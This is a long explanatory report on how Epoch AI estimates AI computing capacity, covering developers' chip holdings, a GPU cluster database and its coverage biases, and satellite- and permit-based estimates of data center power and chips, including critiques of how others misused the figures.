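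The comparison between the two companies also depends on whether to count the chips that run their models on other companies' platforms. Epoch AI includes that compute for Anthropic, which pays for it, and it makes up roughly 10% of Anthropic's total. Epoch AI leaves out the chips Microsoft used to sell access to OpenAI's models, because OpenAI did not pay for them. Including them could add up to 25% to OpenAI's total. In the table, Anthropic has 68% as much compute as OpenAI. That figure would be about 61% if such chips were left out for both companies, and could be as low as 55% if they were included for both.

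Epoch AI's changelog for the database lists only its first release, on September 3, 2026, and newer spending data has appeared since. Anthropic's IPO filing disclosed a compute bill of $8.9 billion for the first half of 2026, less than a third of which went to serving customers, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026). Earlier press reports had implied about $9 billion for the same period, which gives some support to the leaked figures behind the older estimates. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter alone.

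Converting the newer bills into chip counts is risky because rental prices have changed. At $2 per H100e-hour, $40 billion a year would rent about 2.3 million H100e. But Google agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month from October 2026 for about 280,000 H100e, or roughly $4.50 per H100e-hour. At that price, $40 billion would rent only about 1 million.

### Google DeepMind and Meta: guesses about internal shares

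Epoch AI knows roughly how many chips Google and Meta own. Estimating how many of these their AI labs can use is harder, because neither company publishes the split. Google also uses its chips for search and advertising and rents some to outside customers, and Meta also uses its chips to choose which posts and advertisements people see.

Google's finance chief said that about half of its machine learning compute went to its cloud business in 2025. That half includes business customers' use of Gemini, which Epoch AI counts as DeepMind's. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind accounts for 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the rest:

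DeepMind's share = 0.50 × 35% + 0.50 × 57% = 46%

Multiplying the share by the 3.42 million H100e in operation gives about 1.58 million. The share could be anywhere from 32% to 67%, and that uncertainty alone would put the result anywhere from 1.1 to 2.3 million, which covers most of the published interval.

Outside evidence on DeepMind's share of Google's compute is inconclusive. SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepMind's training used about 40% of Google's compute. If so, training would use four-fifths of the half that doesn't go to the cloud business, leaving little for Gemini's consumer users, search and advertising. Alphabet, Google's parent, reports about $17 billion of shared expenses for 2025, mostly AI research. Epoch AI treats this as weak evidence that DeepMind had about 1 million H100e for research, but the $17 billion includes salaries and other costs.

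Epoch AI assumes that Meta's lab gets 33% to 80% of the company's running chips, with a median of just over half, and calls the range "vibe-sy". Analysts on a podcast in mid-2025 guessed that 50–60% of Meta's chips went to recommendations. Meta has since given its lab higher priority, and it began renting extra compute around the end of that year. Epoch AI also has no firm rule for which work counts as frontier AI, so even someone with Meta's internal records would have to decide what to count before producing a comparable number.

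The five medians add up to about 6.1 million H100e. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 16 million H100e were running worldwide at the end of 2025 if installation takes one quarter, and 12 million if it takes two. The five developers would have used 38% of the compute in the first case and about 47% in the second, in which Google and Meta would also have had fewer chips running.

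### Developers the database omits

The users database has no Chinese developers. Epoch AI (2026) says that its choice of companies reflects how far its research has got, and that leading Chinese labs would in principle belong in the database. It believes that the five companies it covers had the most compute in 2025 and 2026. The database also omits the labs inside Microsoft and Amazon, and it is less certain that the five had more compute than those labs. Epoch AI said in May that it knew little about the labs' scale and that they might have a great deal of compute.

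No row covers the chips that Microsoft uses to sell access to OpenAI's models. The upper estimate is that they equal 25% of OpenAI's own compute, which would be about 435,000 H100e, or 70% of what SpaceXAI had.

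## Counting GPU clusters from public reports

A company's chips may be spread over dozens of sites, so its total chip count doesn't show how many can work on one job. Epoch AI's GPU Clusters database lists large groups of chips one by one, using what owners, journalists and researchers have published. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, April 2025) introduced the database and used it to study how fast the largest clusters were growing and who owned them.

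### What counts as a cluster

Pilz and colleagues define a cluster as a set of AI chips on one continuous campus that could support training a large model. They considered counting single buildings, chips within a few miles of each other, or any chips that can train a model together, but public reports rarely describe network links or exact locations well enough to apply those rules. The database counts each campus separately, though Google and OpenAI have reportedly trained models across several. It also includes campuses whose networks may be too slow for large training runs, since a better network adds only 10–20% to the cost.

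Under the original rule, a cluster qualifies if it has at least 1% of the rated speed of the largest known cluster on the day it starts operating. That threshold was below 1,000 H100e until August 2024 and reached 2,000 by March 2025. Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters Documentation* (2025) fixes it at 1,000 H100e for every cluster after 2024. The largest sites now have about a million H100e, so the original rule would require about 10,000. The number of clusters per year is therefore a poor measure of growth.

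### From search results to 470 clusters

Pilz and colleagues ran Google searches for phrases such as "AI supercomputer" and "H100 cluster", covering 2019 to early 2025 in 12-day windows, and also searched country by country. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to extract cluster names and chip counts from more than 20,000 web pages, then checked the roughly 2,500 resulting candidates by hand. They added clusters from the AI Models database, from chip rental listings and from Top500, a list of the fastest supercomputers. Two analysts searched in Chinese.

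Each entry has fields for the chips, speed, owner, location, cost and power. Owners reported the power for only 15% of clusters, and Pilz and colleagues estimated the rest from the number and type of chips. The start date is usually the date of the first report, so it tends to be a few weeks or months late.

"Status" shows whether a cluster exists or is only planned. "Certainty" (Confirmed, Likely or Unlikely) rates how probable it is that the cluster exists, or will exist, roughly as described. The two are independent, so a campus due in 2030 can be rated Likely. There is little official evidence for some of the largest clusters listed as existing. For example, the database lists a Microsoft site in Goodyear, Arizona, with 100,000 H100s as existing and Likely, but Epoch AI notes that almost all the information about it comes from inference and rumor.

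Epoch AI creates a new entry when an upgrade adds more than 20% to a cluster's speed or replaces most of its chips. xAI's Colossus in Memphis has one entry with 100,000 chips from September 2024 and another with 200,000 from February 2025. The "Superseded by" field links them, and anyone adding up compute has to exclude the older entry.

The paper's analysis uses just over half of the entries:

| Reason for removal | Entries removed | Entries left |
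|---|---|---|
| Start | | 825 |
| Too small, or chips that don't qualify | 99 | 726 |
| Possible duplicates | 92 | 634 |
| Not clearly on a single campus | 36 | 598 |
| Rated below Likely | 15 | 583 |
| Planned | 113 | 470 |

Pilz and colleagues treat an entry as a possible duplicate if they think there is more than a 25% chance that it describes the same cluster as another entry. Epoch AI gives the threshold as 20% in its guide to the fields. A rule this strict also removes some genuine clusters, which slightly lowers the totals.

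### Results as of March 2025

The paper's growth rates come from the 57 clusters that ranked among the world's ten fastest when they started operating, between January 2019 and March 2025.

| Leading clusters | Growth per year | 90% confidence interval | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed (16-bit) | 2.5-fold | 2.4–2.7 | 9 months |
| Hardware cost | 1.9-fold | 1.8–2.1 | 1 year |
| Power | 2.0-fold | 1.8–2.2 | 13 months |

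Cost grew 1.92-fold a year and power 1.95-fold before rounding, so each doubled every 12 to 13 months. The number of chips and the speed per chip each grew 1.6-fold a year, so each accounted for about half of the growth in total speed.

The speed of the fastest single cluster grew more slowly than the fitted trend. The fastest in January 2019 was Summit, a US government machine with 27,648 Nvidia V100s. By March 2025 it was Colossus, with 57 times Summit's speed, which is roughly a doubling every year. Summit was far ahead of its time, and Pilz and colleagues found several clusters from 2017 and 2018 that were well above the later trend. A trend line starting two years earlier would probably have been less steep.

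Companies owned less than 40% of the compute in the database in 2019 and about 80% in 2025, while the share owned by governments and universities fell from about 60% to 15%. Some clusters have both kinds of owner. The largest publicly owned machine in March 2025, El Capitan in California, had 22% of the speed of Colossus.

The United States had about 75% of the compute in March 2025 and China about 15%. China's share had been about 20% in 2019 and 40% at the start of 2022, but Pilz and colleagues aren't sure whether that rise was real or came from gaps in the data.

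These shares use 16-bit speed, on which the US clusters together were 4.8 times as fast as the Chinese ones. The paper also gives totals of 850,000 H100e for the United States and 110,000 for China, a ratio of 7.7. To get H100e, Pilz and colleagues divide the fastest speed listed for a cluster, in any format, by the H100's 8-bit speed. Dividing China's 16-bit total of 1.9 × 10^20 operations per second by the H100's 8-bit speed gives 96,000, close to the published 110,000. Most Chinese entries therefore probably have no 8-bit speed listed, and the conversion gives them about half the H100e they should have, so the 16-bit shares are better to quote.

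### Changes since the paper

Epoch AI renamed the database from "AI Supercomputers" to "GPU Clusters" because many of the clusters also do work unrelated to AI. A May 2025 update left the country shares at about three-quarters and 15%. Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters* estimated that total compute grew 2.7-fold a year for companies and 1.8-fold a year for the public sector.

Epoch AI now marks the database as deprecated and directs readers to AI Data Centers. The older database is still useful for the years before 2025 and for smaller clusters, but it is a poor guide to the largest sites of 2026.

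Epoch AI has also changed its power formula, which multiplies the chips' rated power by one factor for the rest of the servers and another for cooling and other overheads. The paper used 2.03 for the servers, and the documentation now uses 1.82. For Colossus, the estimate falls from 312 MW to 280 MW:

200,000 chips × 700 W × 1.82 × 1.10 = 280 MW

Pilz and colleagues' projection for 2026 was too low. They expected the leading cluster to have about 500,000 H100e and need 600 MW in June 2026, and to reach a million H100e and 1 GW a year later. By July 2026 Abilene already had more than a million H100e, and New Carlisle was drawing more than 1 GW. Epoch AI found in September 2026 that the record for power at a single data center had doubled every ten months since mid-2024, compared with every 13 months in the paper.

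### How much of the world's compute the database covers

Pilz and colleagues estimate that the database covered 10–20% of the compute in the world's AI clusters as of March 2025. They based this on several comparisons with outside figures, so the range is a judgment and not a confidence interval.

One comparison used chip production. The operating clusters had about 1.2 million chips, while press reports and analysts' estimates implied that 9.6 to 13.1 million had been made by the end of 2024. That is 9–12.5%, but it varies greatly by chip:

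| Chip | Estimated production | In the database | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 and H200 | 2.5–4.5 million | 830,000 | 18–33% |
| AMD MI300 | 400,000 | 72,000 | 18% |
| Nvidia A100 | 1.5–3 million | 234,000 | 8–16% |
| Google TPUs | Over 4 million | 95,000 | Under 2.5% |
| Nvidia H800 and A800, for China | Over 200,000 | 2,000 | Under 1% |
| Nvidia H20, for China | 1 million | 0 | 0% |

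The paper puts coverage of the H100 and H200 at 20–37%, but that range would need about 913,000 chips in the database, and the paper's table has 830,000. The high production estimate was also too high. Nvidia's chief executive gave a total of only 4 million for these chips as late as October 2025, so coverage was above 20%.

Nvidia and AMD sell to many customers and like to publicize large installations, while Google uses most of its TPUs itself and has less reason to describe them.

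The team also compared the database with reports of how many Nvidia chips eight large companies had. The database included 340,000 of about 2.1 to 2.5 million chips, or 14–16%. For China, it included 10–20% of the total estimated by the research firm IDC.

The last comparison used the 25 largest training runs in the AI Models database. Pilz and colleagues found a confirmed or plausible cluster for 12 of them. Three of those clusters were included only because someone had described the training run, so they are not evidence of how well the search worked. Without them, the search found clusters for 9 of the 25 runs.

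Epoch AI's later sales estimates support the overall range. The US, Chinese and EU clusters total about 1 million H100e, or about 14% of the nearly 7 million that Epoch AI now estimates had been sold through 2024. Adding the clusters in other countries would raise that share.

### What unequal coverage does to shares and growth

Pilz and colleagues believe that the distribution in their data is "broadly representative" despite the low coverage. A database that included 15% of each owner's chips would get every share right, so low coverage distorts shares only when coverage differs between owners.

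Suppose country A has 600 units of compute and country B has 400, and both grow 2.5-fold in a year. A database finds 15% of A's compute but only 5% of B's.

| | Country A | Country B | Total | A's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real compute, year 1 | 600 | 400 | 1,000 | 60% |
| Real compute, year 2 | 1,500 | 1,000 | 2,500 | 60% |
| In the database, year 1 | 90 | 20 | 110 | 82% |
| In the database, year 2 | 225 | 50 | 275 | 82% |

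The database gets the growth rate exactly right and A's share wrong by 22 percentage points. In general:

A ÷ B in the database = real A ÷ B × (coverage of A ÷ coverage of B)

Growth in the database = real growth × (coverage at the end ÷ coverage at the start)

A growth rate can still be wrong if coverage changes. If B's owners become more secretive and coverage there falls from 5% to 2.5%, B's compute appears to grow only 1.25-fold. The estimated growth of the total can also be wrong when coverage is stable but the countries' compute grows at different rates. If A doubles and B triples, the real total grows 2.4-fold, but the database total grows only 2.2-fold because B makes up too small a share of it.

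The table below uses the same arithmetic to show how far off the 75% and 15% could be. It keeps the database's assumed coverage of compute in the rest of the world at 15% and varies coverage of the United States and China within the paper's range of 10–20%.

| Coverage of the US | Coverage of China | Real US share | Real Chinese share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 15% | 75% | 15% |
| 15% | 10% | 70% | 21% |
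| 15% | 20% | 78% | 12% |
| 20% | 10% | 63% | 25% |
| 10% | 20% | 84% | 8% |

The United States is far ahead in every row, so its lead holds if the coverage range is right, but the exact shares are much less certain. Epoch AI's newer estimate of about 10% for China is inside this range.

For companies the claim fails. Pilz and colleagues don't analyze shares by company or chip type for this reason. An appendix does list chip shares, with a warning that they are probably not representative, and anyone can calculate company shares from the download. Among the eight companies in their comparison, Meta has 44% of the chips in the database but at most 17% of the chips in the outside reports:

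| Company | Nvidia chips reported | In the database | Share of the eight in the database | Share of the eight in reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 350,000 | 149,000 | 44% | 14–17% |
| Microsoft | 475,000–855,000 | 118,000 | 35% | 23–35% |
| CoreWeave | 175,000 | 57,000 | 17% | 7–8% |
| ByteDance | 310,000 | 8,000 | 2% | 13–15% |
| Google | 170,000 | 8,000 | 2% | 7–8% |

The table lists no chips for Amazon, Apple or Tencent, although the paper's summary gives 10% coverage for Amazon. The outside reports are also rough, because some cover only purchases in 2024 and Google's figure excludes its TPUs.

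Governments publish more about their machines than companies do, so the shift towards company ownership was probably larger than the database shows. If the database was twice as likely to include a public cluster as a private one, companies' real share in 2025 would have been nearly 90% instead of the recorded 80%.

Adding a single cluster can also change the total for a small group of clusters a lot. In monthly totals that the US Federal Reserve compiled from the database, China's compute doubles between February and March 2024. A country's growth rate over a year or two may therefore reflect a few announcements.

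### Use in a central bank note and a country ranking

In *The Global Trade Effects of the AI Infrastructure Boom*, de Soyres, Haag and colleagues (2026) at the Federal Reserve used the clusters' combined speed to show how quickly AI computing capacity was growing. They state the 10–20% coverage, call the Chinese figures a lower bound and put planned clusters in a separate chart, which they warn is not a forecast. Using the data to show growth is sound, because they measure growth better than anything else.

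Even so, their totals appear to count some chips twice. The Federal Reserve's *The Global Trade Effects of the AI Infrastructure Boom, Accessible Data* gives monthly figures in units of 10^18 operations per second. The US total rises by 100 in September 2024, when Colossus opened with 100,000 chips, and by 198 in February 2025, when it reached 200,000. Since 198 is the speed of the whole enlarged cluster, the first 100,000 chips seem to have stayed in the total as a separate cluster. Without the duplicate, US growth from December 2024 to June 2025 falls from 23% to 12%.

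The same file implies that the United States had 69% of the compute in July 2025 and China 18%, compared with the paper's 75% and 15% for March. Later additions to the database and different handling of upgrades can explain a gap of this size, so a quoted share should come with its date and the filters used to calculate it.

An earlier Federal Reserve note was less careful. *The State of AI Competition in Advanced Economies* (Haag, 2025) describes the United States as "controlling an estimated 74 percent of global high-end AI compute" and mentions the 10–20% coverage only in the note under the chart. The 74% is a share of the clusters in the database, based on where they are. Pilz and colleagues warn that a cluster's location doesn't show who owns or uses it, since foreign companies own some clusters and customers can rent many from abroad.

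The clearest misuse is *The World's Top AI Superpowers in 2025*, a ranking by the Texas data center company TRG Datacenters. It gives the United States 39.7 million H100e, the United Arab Emirates 23.1 million, Saudi Arabia 7.2 million and China, in seventh place, only 400,000. The total for the ten countries listed is about 79 million H100e, roughly four times Epoch AI's estimate for all AI chips sold worldwide through 2025.

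TRG Datacenters' ranking includes planned clusters. Three phases of one planned campus in Abu Dhabi account for about 22.8 million of the Emirates' total H100 equivalents, and the last phase, at 20 million, seems to include the other two. Half of the US total is a possible Meta campus that Epoch AI labels a rumor and rates Unlikely. The ranking also lists 188,000 chips for the Emirates, which would make each one equal to 123 H100s. The ratio is this high because the largest planned entries have an estimated speed but no chip count.

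The National, an Abu Dhabi newspaper, repeated the ranking in *UAE and Saudi Arabia among world's top three AI superpowers, analysis finds* (Combs, 2025) without saying that the ranking counted unbuilt sites. China ranked so low partly because the database has few large planned projects there. De Soyres and colleagues left China out of their chart of planned clusters for the same reason. Epoch AI offers a processed download that removes duplicates and low-certainty rumors, but a user who wants current capacity should also check that every remaining row has the status "Existing".

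## Measuring data centers from satellite images and permits

Satellite images, unlike press releases, can show whether a campus exists. Epoch AI's AI Data Centers database combines them with permits and company statements to estimate each site's power and compute over time. The database launched with 13 American sites (*Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, 2025). By November 2026 it had 96, with a combined IT power of 15.1 GW.

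Epoch AI counts buildings as one data center if they are near each other (usually within 10 km), share a chip owner or an operator, and run AI chips. The buildings don't need a network between them.

Other estimators draw site boundaries more widely. According to Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026*, SemiAnalysis ranks two groups of Google campuses at the top, one around Omaha and one around Columbus, Ohio. Epoch AI lists the campuses in each group separately, and none of them is among its five largest sites by power. In Epoch AI's September table, Google's New Albany and Columbus sites had 339 MW and 216 MW of IT power in February 2026. Together they had 555 MW, more than any single site except New Carlisle.

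### Finding and recognizing a site

Most searches start from a company announcement, a news story, another database or a social media post. For example, The New York Times reported that Amazon was building in Madison County, Mississippi. Epoch AI searched free satellite images of the county and found a large patch of newly cleared land with buildings that matched an Amazon data center it already knew in Indiana. It also found an Amazon site and a Microsoft site while looking for Meta's Prometheus site near Columbus.

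A site generally has to reach about 100 MW of IT power when complete to enter the database, with a lower threshold outside the United States. It should also have started operating in 2024 or later. Epoch AI includes planned sites only if construction has begun and it thinks they have a good chance of being finished.

From above, a data center looks much like a warehouse or a factory. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes three features that together set it apart:

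- cooling equipment around the building or on its roof, usually rectangular units with fans on top
- backup generators, which are smaller rectangular units in a row beside the building
- a substation, which in the United States usually looks like a grey slab with boxes and cables on it

*Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* (2026), from the Federation of American Scientists, adds some ways to tell similar objects apart. The federation is a policy research group that has long used satellite images to examine nuclear sites. Backup generators, unlike cooling units, have no fans. Gas turbines that supply the main power are larger than backup generators and have round exhaust stacks. A big building with only trucks and loading bays around it is probably a warehouse. The substation may be indoors in hot countries such as the United Arab Emirates, and a substation next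 to a data center may serve a different customer.

Image resolution limits what an analyst can see. The free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites have pixels 10 meters wide, small enough to show cleared land and new roofs. The Federation says recognizing most equipment takes a resolution of about 50 centimeters or better, and counting the small fans on a cooling unit takes 30 centimeters or better.

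### Reading permits

American data centers normally need an air quality permit because their diesel backup generators pollute the air. The application lists the number of generators and the capacity of each, and often the address, owner, blueprints and number of planned buildings. Operators often install enough backup power to run the whole site at peak demand, so total generator capacity is a rough measure of the site's size. The largest AI data centers increasingly have much less backup, so this method underestimates their size.

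Gas turbines also need permits, and images can show whether a company complies. The Federation reports that xAI had permission for 15 temporary turbines at its Colossus site in Memphis, but photographs taken from an airplane showed 35 by April 2025. After complaints, xAI began removing the extra ones. It received approval for 15 permanent turbines that July, and a satellite image from October showed 12.

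Local governments differ in what they publish, and some put nothing online. Without permits, Epoch AI has little evidence about buildings before construction starts.

### Dating construction

Company announcements can be well ahead of construction. The Federation compared images of a 100 MW data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, with statements by its builder, Khazna. Khazna announced on April 21, 2025 that the steel structures were complete, but an image from April 3 shows unfinished foundations, and the steel was only nearing completion in August. Khazna may have meant something else by its statement. It had planned to open the site by the third quarter of 2025, but later moved the first phase to December 2026.

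A satellite image can't show whether the chips inside are running, so Epoch AI infers the opening date. At Google's Omaha site, it counted the first building as operational in April 2024 because the roof had been finished for six months and the equipment outside had looked complete for five.

Epoch AI at first overestimated how much of OpenAI's Stargate data center in Abilene was operating. *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* notes that Buildings 3 and 4 looked complete in an image from March 24, 2026, but had fewer parked cars than the first two. The first version of Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026), dated April 17, counted all four buildings as operating, with 0.6 GW of total power. Five days later, Oracle posted that 200 MW was in operation, which matches only two buildings. The corrected version (Stewart and Cottier, 2026) gives 0.3 GW, and the database now dates Buildings 3 and 4 to late May.

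In September Oracle told investors that it had delivered six of the eight buildings at Abilene, with 618 MW. Epoch AI extrapolated the November 1 date it gives for the last two. In March, Building 8 looked about the way Building 3 had seven months before its estimated opening, so Epoch AI added seven months. Of the site's "current" 824 MW, Oracle has confirmed 618 MW and Epoch AI has inferred 206 MW. The figure of 1,019,000 H100e is also for November, and the dated entries list 412 MW and 509,000 H100e for July.

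At launch, Epoch AI forecast when several sites would reach 1 GW of total power. Multiplying its later IT power figures by 1.2 to 1.4, to allow for cooling and other overheads, gives a test of those forecasts:

| Site | Forecast in November 2025 | Date in later entries |
|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle | January 2026 | March 2026 |
| Colossus 2 | February 2026 | June 2026 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | March 2026 (borderline) | Not reached by November 2026 |
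| Abilene | July 2026 | November 2026 (estimate) |

All four sites passed the threshold at least two months after the projected date. Epoch AI explains that each date in its analysis of building speeds is the earliest at which it expected a site to pass the threshold, so some delay is normal. For planning, it is safer to add a few months to a projected date.

### From cooling equipment to power

Nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so a site's cooling capacity puts a limit on its computing. Epoch AI collected the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and fitted a model that predicts a unit's capacity from its type, floor space, and number and size of fans. It then calculates:

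IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

Total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

The cooling overhead accounts for heat from lights and power supplies, which the cooling system also removes. PUE, or power usage effectiveness, is the ratio of a site's total power to its IT power. Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for hyperscalers such as Google and 1.4 for others, unless it has better evidence. It sets these values above the yearly averages that companies report (1.09 for Google in 2025) because cooling needs more power on hot days.

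One building at Google's Omaha site has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. The model gives them a combined capacity of 210.5 MW, or about 30 MW per tower. A permit document states the towers' capacity as a flow of water, 144,480 gallons per minute. By industry convention, 3 gallons per minute correspond to one "cooling tower ton", which is 4,396 watts:

144,480 ÷ 3 = 48,160 tons

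48,160 × 4,396 W = 211.7 MW

The model is within 1% of the permit, but this checks only the capacity of the towers, not the power of the chips they cool. With an overhead between 1 and 1.2, the formula would put the building's IT power at 175 to 210 MW, more than twice the 79 MW in Epoch AI's entry. Google may have installed spare towers, or towers rated well above what the building needs. Epoch AI also lists 79 MW for single buildings at Google's Papillion and Council Bluffs sites, so the figure probably comes from a standard Google design.

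### From power to chips

When Epoch AI knows a site's IT power but not its chips, it works out the number:

Number of chips = IT power ÷ (chip power × server overhead × IT overhead)

The server overhead covers processors, memory and networking inside the servers, and the IT overhead, which Epoch AI sets at 1.14, covers other computing equipment. For Nvidia chips it takes the server overhead from datasheets. For others it uses a combined factor of 1.74, which comes from Nvidia's 72-chip Blackwell rack and so fits Abilene as well. Abilene has 103 MW of IT power per building, and Nvidia rates each B200 in these racks at 1,200 W:

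103,000,000 W ÷ (1,200 W × 1.74) ≈ 49,300 chips

Crusoe, the company that built the site, disclosed 50,000 chips per building, so the formula is very close. Epoch AI uses 50,400, which is exactly 700 racks of 72. Each chip is rated at 5 × 10^15 operations per second in 8-bit format:

50,400 × (5 × 10^15) ÷ (1.979 × 10^15) ≈ 127,000 H100e

Eight such buildings give the published 1,019,000 H100e.

Epoch AI compared six estimates of total power per building at Abilene, some from direct reports and others from its cooling and chip models. They ranged from 139 to 190 MW, and Epoch settled on 147 MW. Oracle later reported 618 MW of IT power for six buildings, or 103 MW each, which is 144 MW of total power per building at a PUE of 1.4. This supports Epoch's choice, but Oracle's figure isn't fully independent because Crusoe had already reported the same 103 MW. Using only the highest of the six estimates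 would have given a figure about 30% too high.

The type of chip in Abilene's later buildings is less certain. Epoch AI inferred that Buildings 3 and 4 hold B300s, partly because their cooling units are slightly larger. At the 2,258 W per B300 that Epoch AI assumes for CoreWeave, 50,400 of them would need 114 MW. If Buildings 3 to 6 each held that many, the six buildings would need about 665 MW, 8% more than Oracle reported. The uncertainty about chip type doesn't affect the compute figure, because Epoch AI credits each building with the same 127,000 H100e.

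At sites where no company has named the chips, the choice matters far more. Epoch AI assumes that a building holds whatever its owner was buying one quarter earlier. (It takes this from AI Chip Owners, leaving out the parts that rest on its own data center estimates.) Omaha's five buildings, two of them not yet started, all have the same power:

| Omaha building | Operational | IT power | Compute added (H100e) |
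|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | April 2024 | 79 MW | 40,000 |
| 2 | November 2024 | 79 MW | 48,000 |
| 3 | June 2026 (estimate) | 79 MW | 111,000 |
| 4 | January 2028 (projection) | 79 MW | 304,000 |
| 5 | July 2028 (projection) | 79 MW | 401,000 |

Epoch AI projects ten times as much compute in the last building as in the first only because it assumes the last will use newer chips. Buildings 4 and 5 account for 78% of the site's projected 904,000 H100e, but the land for them was still empty in the May 2026 image.

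These assumptions can also change quickly. In June Epoch AI listed the first two buildings at 65,000 H100e and projected 320,000 for the whole site by July 2027. By September it listed the same two buildings at 88,000 and projected 904,000 for the whole site a year later.

### What the cost figures contain

Epoch AI estimates capital cost at $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power: $26 billion for servers and networks and $12 billion for land, buildings and utilities. In November 2025 it used $44 billion per gigawatt. It applies one rate to every site, regardless of the chips, owner or year, because the cost of AI chips per watt has stayed nearly flat.

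The cost column is therefore the power column multiplied by a fixed rate. Omaha's $9.0 billion for 237 MW and Abilene's $31.2 billion for 824 MW both work out to about $38 billion per gigawatt, although Google uses its own TPUs in Omaha and Oracle uses Nvidia chips in Abilene. The cost figures are useful for judging a project's scale, but not for comparing how cheaply companies build. A change in a cost figure between versions of the database may reflect only a new rate.

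### How accurate the power estimates are

Epoch AI obtained the true cooling capacity in two cases, and its model was almost exactly right in both. In other cases it compared the model's estimates with reference values, such as IT power estimated from a known number of chips. Those estimates were between 77% and 118% of the reference values.

These results probably overstate the model's accuracy, because Epoch AI found larger errors at first and then adjusted the model using the same reference data. Product specifications suggest that a unit's real capacity could be anywhere from half to twice what the model predicts, depending on how the operator runs it. For xAI's first Colossus site, the Federation reports that Epoch AI's cooling calculations gave roughly 200 to 500 MW, compared with a published capacity of 300 MW.

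Epoch AI judges that 80% of its IT power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Most of its other databases use 90% intervals. If the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, a factor of 1.4 at 80% is equivalent to about 1.54 at 90%, which is close to the typical interval in the chip sales database.

Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* ranks New Carlisle first in November with 1,037 MW, followed by Colossus 2 with 946 MW and Abilene with 824 MW. The first two are 10% apart, well within the error, so either could be larger. Abilene's figure is more certain than the general rule suggests because two companies have reported its power. Compute estimates include the error in power plus any error from guessing the wrong chips.

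All these figures are capacities. Epoch AI puts the average power draw at 60–80% of capacity, because of idle time and maintenance.

### Where the method fails

The largest error Epoch AI describes was in its estimate for Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin. Epoch mistook the large fans beside the first building for evaporative cooling towers and estimated 1.5 GW, which it realized was impossible for a building of that size. The fans were part of air-cooled condensers, which remove much less heat per fan because they don't evaporate water.

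The mistake is understandable because Fairwater Wisconsin's fans are about the same size as those on Omaha's towers. Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft announces world's most powerful AI data center* describes 172 fans, each 20 feet (6.1 meters) across. The model assigns about 15 MW of cooling to each Omaha fan. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* now lists 369 MW of IT power for the first building, so if all 172 fans serve it, each handles little more than 2 MW. Epoch AI noticed the error because the answer was absurd, but a 50% error in a smaller building might have looked plausible.

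The cooling model doesn't work for Amazon's standard buildings because they have no obvious fans outside, yet one building can hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips use more power in less space. Epoch AI also sometimes uses thermal images from drones, mainly to tell whether a site is running. As a next step, the Federation suggests using thermal satellites such as HotSat-2, which launched in March 2026 and can distinguish details 3.5 meters across.

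Plans also change after construction begins. OpenAI planned to expand Abilene from 1.2 to 2.1 GW of total power but withdrew, and Microsoft took over the adjacent 900 MW site. At Fairwater, Microsoft replaced its design for the northern part of the campus with one for nine buildings, and had regraded the land by May 2026. Epoch AI now projects that all nine will open on the same day in May 2028, because it assumes each will take two years to build.

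Some apparent changes in Fairwater's size come from a switch between total power and IT power. Epoch AI's *Microsoft's Fairwater data center will use more power than Los Angeles* (2025) projected 3.3 GW of total power by late 2027, while the current entry lists 2,263 MW of IT power in 2028. At a PUE of 1.2 to 1.4, the newer figure is equivalent to 2.7 to 3.2 GW of total power, so the planned size has fallen only a little, and the main change is the delay.

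In June, Epoch AI named Meta's Prometheus the largest AI data center in the world by compute, estimating that it had 760,000 H100e at the end of May and would reach a million in October. By November, Prometheus was no longer in the top five, even though fifth place had 637,000 H100e, so Epoch AI must have lowered its estimate or moved its dates back. The June finding that the record for compute at one site had doubled every seven months still holds without Prometheus, because New Carlisle's 690,000 H100e in March gives nearly the same pace.

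Even a perfect estimate of a building's compute may not show who uses it. Epoch AI names a chip owner for 90% of its sites and a user for 74%, and labels each name confident, likely or speculative. For example, it labels Google DeepMind's use of the Omaha site speculative. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* reports that two new buildings are going up on the campus, but Epoch AI doesn't know whether Microsoft will be the tenant. Anyone adding up compute by AI developer from this database should say how many of the user names are confident.

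### How much of the world's compute the database covers

At launch, the 13 sites had about 2.5 million H100e, which Epoch AI estimated was about 15% of all the AI compute delivered worldwide. For December 3, 2026, it estimates 46% of the compute in operation, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%.

Most of the increase comes from adding sites to the database, so comparing the totals in two versions would greatly overstate growth. The dated entries in a single version give a better measure, but they also overstate growth in the early years because Epoch AI mostly leaves out data centers that opened before 2024. The two percentages also have different denominators. Counting only chips already in operation would have raised the 15% to around 20%.

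The interval is wide because coverage is one uncertain number divided by another. The numerator is the compute at the 96 sites. Many of the site estimates share the same assumptions, so one mistake can affect several of them in the same direction. For example, Google owned 17 of the sites in the June table, and if Epoch AI dates a new TPU's arrival too early, it overestimates the compute at all the affected sites. If each site's error were independent, the errors would mostly cancel, and the total would be uncertain by only several percent.

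The fraction's denominator is all the AI compute running worldwide, which nobody measures directly. Epoch AI calculates it by subtracting chips not yet installed from its estimate of chips sold. At the stock's recent growth rates, assuming an installation time of 6 months instead of 1.5 lowers the estimate of running compute by a factor of 1.4 to 1.6. That difference alone could explain between a third and a half of the interval's width on a logarithmic scale, and uncertainty in sales also contributes.

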